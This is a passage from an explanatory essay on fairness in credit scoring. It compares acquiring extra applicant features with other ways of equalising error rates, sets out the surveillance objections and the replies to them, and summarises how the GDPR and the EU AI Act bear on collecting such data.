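where the shortfall is 1 minus the score. Each informative feature reduces both errors in the same proportion. At the bank, a complete set of rent histories lowers the shortfall from 0.25 to 0.11 for older repayers and from 0.50 to 0.18 for young ones. To equalise the two, the bank must learn more about the young or use less of what it knows about the old.

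Group budgets achieved this equality on the Mexican and Adult datasets. When both methods were allowed the same average number of features per person, group budgets also gave both groups much lower errors than randomisation did.

The second test required equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. Active acquisition achieved both on the Mexican, German credit and heart data. It generally made fewer errors than randomisation at the same cost, and individual budgets tended to do better than group budgets. On the Adult data, however, no allocation of features could equalise both rates for white and non-white people.

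This is good evidence that a decision maker with a limited budget should not spend it equally on everyone. The evidence is weaker if the features are already on file. Urban households in the Mexican data were easier to classify than rural ones. If the model already uses every feature for rural households, it can equalise errors only by using fewer for urban households, which raises some of the same objections as randomisation. The German credit and heart results come from test sets of only about 200 people each, so some of the equality may be chance.

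Later work helps explain why individual budgets did better. *AFABench* (2025), a benchmark for active feature acquisition, distinguishes a hard budget, which caps spending on each person, from a soft one, which sets a price on features and lets spending vary. *Non-Myopic Active Feature Acquisition via Pathwise Policy Gradients* (2026) notes that, at the same average cost, the best soft-budget policy is at least as accurate as the best hard-budget one. The soft-budget policy can spend less on easy cases and more on difficult ones. However, this result concerns average accuracy, and a policy could improve the average while widening the gap between groups.

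### Guaranteeing a benefit instead of equal errors

In Cai and colleagues' model, a lender also pays for extra information about selected applicants. It aims for the greatest total benefit to society, subject to a minimum benefit for each group, rather than for equal error rates. Cai and colleagues argue that equalising error rates can harm the group it is meant to help. The lender decides once whether to screen each applicant, and the cost of screening reduces the money available for loans.

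In one example, a lender has $2,000 and 13 applicants. Each loan costs $400, and screening an applicant costs $50. Five applicants have full credit histories, and a loan to each has an expected benefit of $750. The other eight have no formal history, and a loan to each has an expected benefit of $500, but screening would show that loans to about half of them would bring $1,000 and loans to the rest would bring nothing.

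Without screening, the lender makes five loans to the people with credit histories, for a total benefit of $3,750. If it screens the other eight for $400, it can afford only four loans, but it expects to find four people whose loans would each bring a benefit of $1,000, for a total of $4,000. All the loans go to people without credit histories, and the five applicants who would otherwise have received loans get nothing. An increase in total benefit can therefore leave one group much worse off. A minimum benefit for that group would prevent this.

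In larger cases, the algorithm looks for the best policy by trying many combinations of cut-offs for the groups. For each combination, it works out whom to screen within the budget. It usually picks applicants near a cut-off, because screening is worthwhile only if the result could change the decision.

Cai and colleagues then tried the method on the German credit data. The lender had $150,000 to spend, with each loan costing $1,000 and each screening $100. They counted a repaid loan as a benefit of $1,000 and a default as a loss of $200. The target group was the 28% of people who did not own their homes, 60% of whom were creditworthy. The lender had to produce at least $50,000 of benefit for this group.

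Without screening, a loan to someone in the group is worth 0.6 × $1,000 − 0.4 × $200 = $520 on average, so the lender needs about 96 of its 150 loans to reach $50,000. Screening lets it reach $50,000 with fewer loans by choosing borrowers who are more likely to repay. The total benefit to everyone rises 17%, from $102,000 to $119,000.

The size of that gain is uncertain because the experiment used a model's estimates as the applicants' true chances of repaying, and that model was trained on the same 1,000 people. The lender must also know in advance how much screening is likely to reveal, although Cai and colleagues suggest learning this from a small random sample. A bank could test rent histories on such a sample before buying them for every applicant.

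### Whether the extra questions are fair

Cooper objects that data collection is often a form of surveillance, and that such remedies direct more of it at groups that governments and companies already watch closely. The paper's examples include the tracking of Black activists in the United States, Japanese Americans during the Second World War, and Muslims since 2001. Collecting more features only from the disadvantaged group makes that group responsible for producing fair results, while the advantaged group keeps more of its privacy.

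Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, add that answering the same question can harm some people more than others. For example, transgender people risk discrimination if they disclose their gender identity. A later study of active acquisition nevertheless gave each feature the same cost for everyone. Cooper and Abrams suggest first deciding how much surveillance is tolerable, which might be none or only a few high-quality features, and treating that limit as a constraint.

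Dutta and colleagues reply that the objection may hold for surveillance of whole populations but not for people who apply for something. A job applicant usually wants to move from a CV check to an interview, and a patient in pain wants the doctor to run more tests. These people consent, and the institution has controls to protect their data. If asking only one group seems unfair, they say, the institution can always collect the feature from all groups.

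Consent is a reasonable defence when applicants would otherwise be refused automatically. Someone with no credit history may be glad to show a lender years of paid electricity bills. But consent means less when only one group can withhold it without losing the loan. At the one-column bank, an older applicant who declines to supply a rent history still scores 0.75 and gets the loan, while a young applicant who declines scores 0.50 and is refused. An applicant's consent also does not cover the past borrowers whose histories the bank needs for training, and who gain nothing from supplying them.

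Applicants also bear burdens that the bank may not count. Galwaduge and Samarabandu (2026), in *Explanations-Driven Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse*, mention privacy, time and the expertise needed to gather the information. Their method favours features that would help show a refused applicant what to change. On seven datasets, it needed far fewer features than existing methods for similar accuracy. The number of questions is therefore partly a design choice, though the researchers did not measure whether the reduction extended to disadvantaged groups.

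Collecting the feature from everyone makes the burden more equal, but as the earlier exam-score example showed, it can leave most of the gap between groups in place, and can widen it if the feature is more informative about the advantaged group. Dutta and colleagues accept that if every group becomes more separable, the standard for an ideal dataset rises too.

Their reply therefore works best when the bank asks everyone for a feature that is especially informative about the disadvantaged group. Without such a feature, the bank may have to choose between equal burdens and equal error rates. Cooper thinks collecting extra information for mortgage decisions would almost certainly be unfair, but might be more tolerable in health care. That view seems too strict for applicants whom the bank would otherwise refuse for lack of information, provided it asks for little and the answers can change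 its decision. Acquiring more examples does not avoid the problem entirely, since searching for members of a small group can also expose them to surveillance.

### What European law requires

A bank in the European Union must also comply with Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose. Under this principle, known as data minimisation, the bank can add columns but needs a reason for each one. It would probably struggle to justify collecting fifty columns from everyone to see which ones work. A test on a small sample, followed by a stopping rule that ends the questions early, fits the principle better.

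The EU's AI Act sets rules for the training data of high-risk systems, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Under the legal text, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 10*, the data must be "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", error-free and complete for their intended purpose. The European Commission's *Article 10* page, based on the law as at 27 July 2026, omits these qualifiers and summarises the requirement as data that are relevant, representative and free of errors. Providers, the companies that develop the systems, must also look for biases and gaps in the data.

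These rules do not specify whether a bank should buy more examples or more features. Representativeness mostly concerns examples, freedom from error includes the labels, and completeness could support adding a missing feature. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the GDPR continues to apply alongside these rules. A bank therefore can't use the AI Act's call for complete data to justify collecting whatever it likes.

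The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). They will apply to stand-alone systems such as credit scoring from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. The law firm A&O Shearman reported during the negotiations that both the Parliament and the Council wanted these fixed dates.

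The same amendment changed the rules on sensitive data. The GDPR gives special protection to information such as ethnic origin, health and religion, which makes it harder to check whether a model treats people equally regardless of these characteristics. The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems process such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extends this permission, in a new Article 4a, to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems. The processing must be strictly necessary, and the earlier safeguards still apply. According to the preamble, the permission should be available before the high-risk duties begin, so that providers can prepare.

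Age and sex are not among the specially protected categories, so a bank doesn't need this permission to compare its error rates for young and old borrowers. It may need the permission to compare ethnic groups, or disabled and non-disabled applicants. But the permission is for finding and correcting bias, and the safeguards include deleting the data once the bias is corrected, so it is a poor basis for permanently adding ethnicity or health to the data used to score applicants.

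Before the amendment passed, the EU's data protection authorities recommended limiting such processing to what is strictly necessary and clearly defining its scope, the National Law Review reported. The European Disability Forum went further in a briefing (EDF, 2026), calling for stronger duties on developers and users of AI and warning that easier processing of sensitive data is especially dangerous for groups that already face discrimination. Its warning is close to Cooper and Abrams's objection, but the permission covers data for finding and correcting bias, not extra features for scoring applicants.

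The GDPR may also change. In October 2026, the member states agreed their position on a separate proposal that would make it easier to train AI on personal data, according to *Digitaler Omnibus*, a page of the German news site netzpolitik.org. The proposal is not yet law, so a bank that adds a column now must follow the existing rules.
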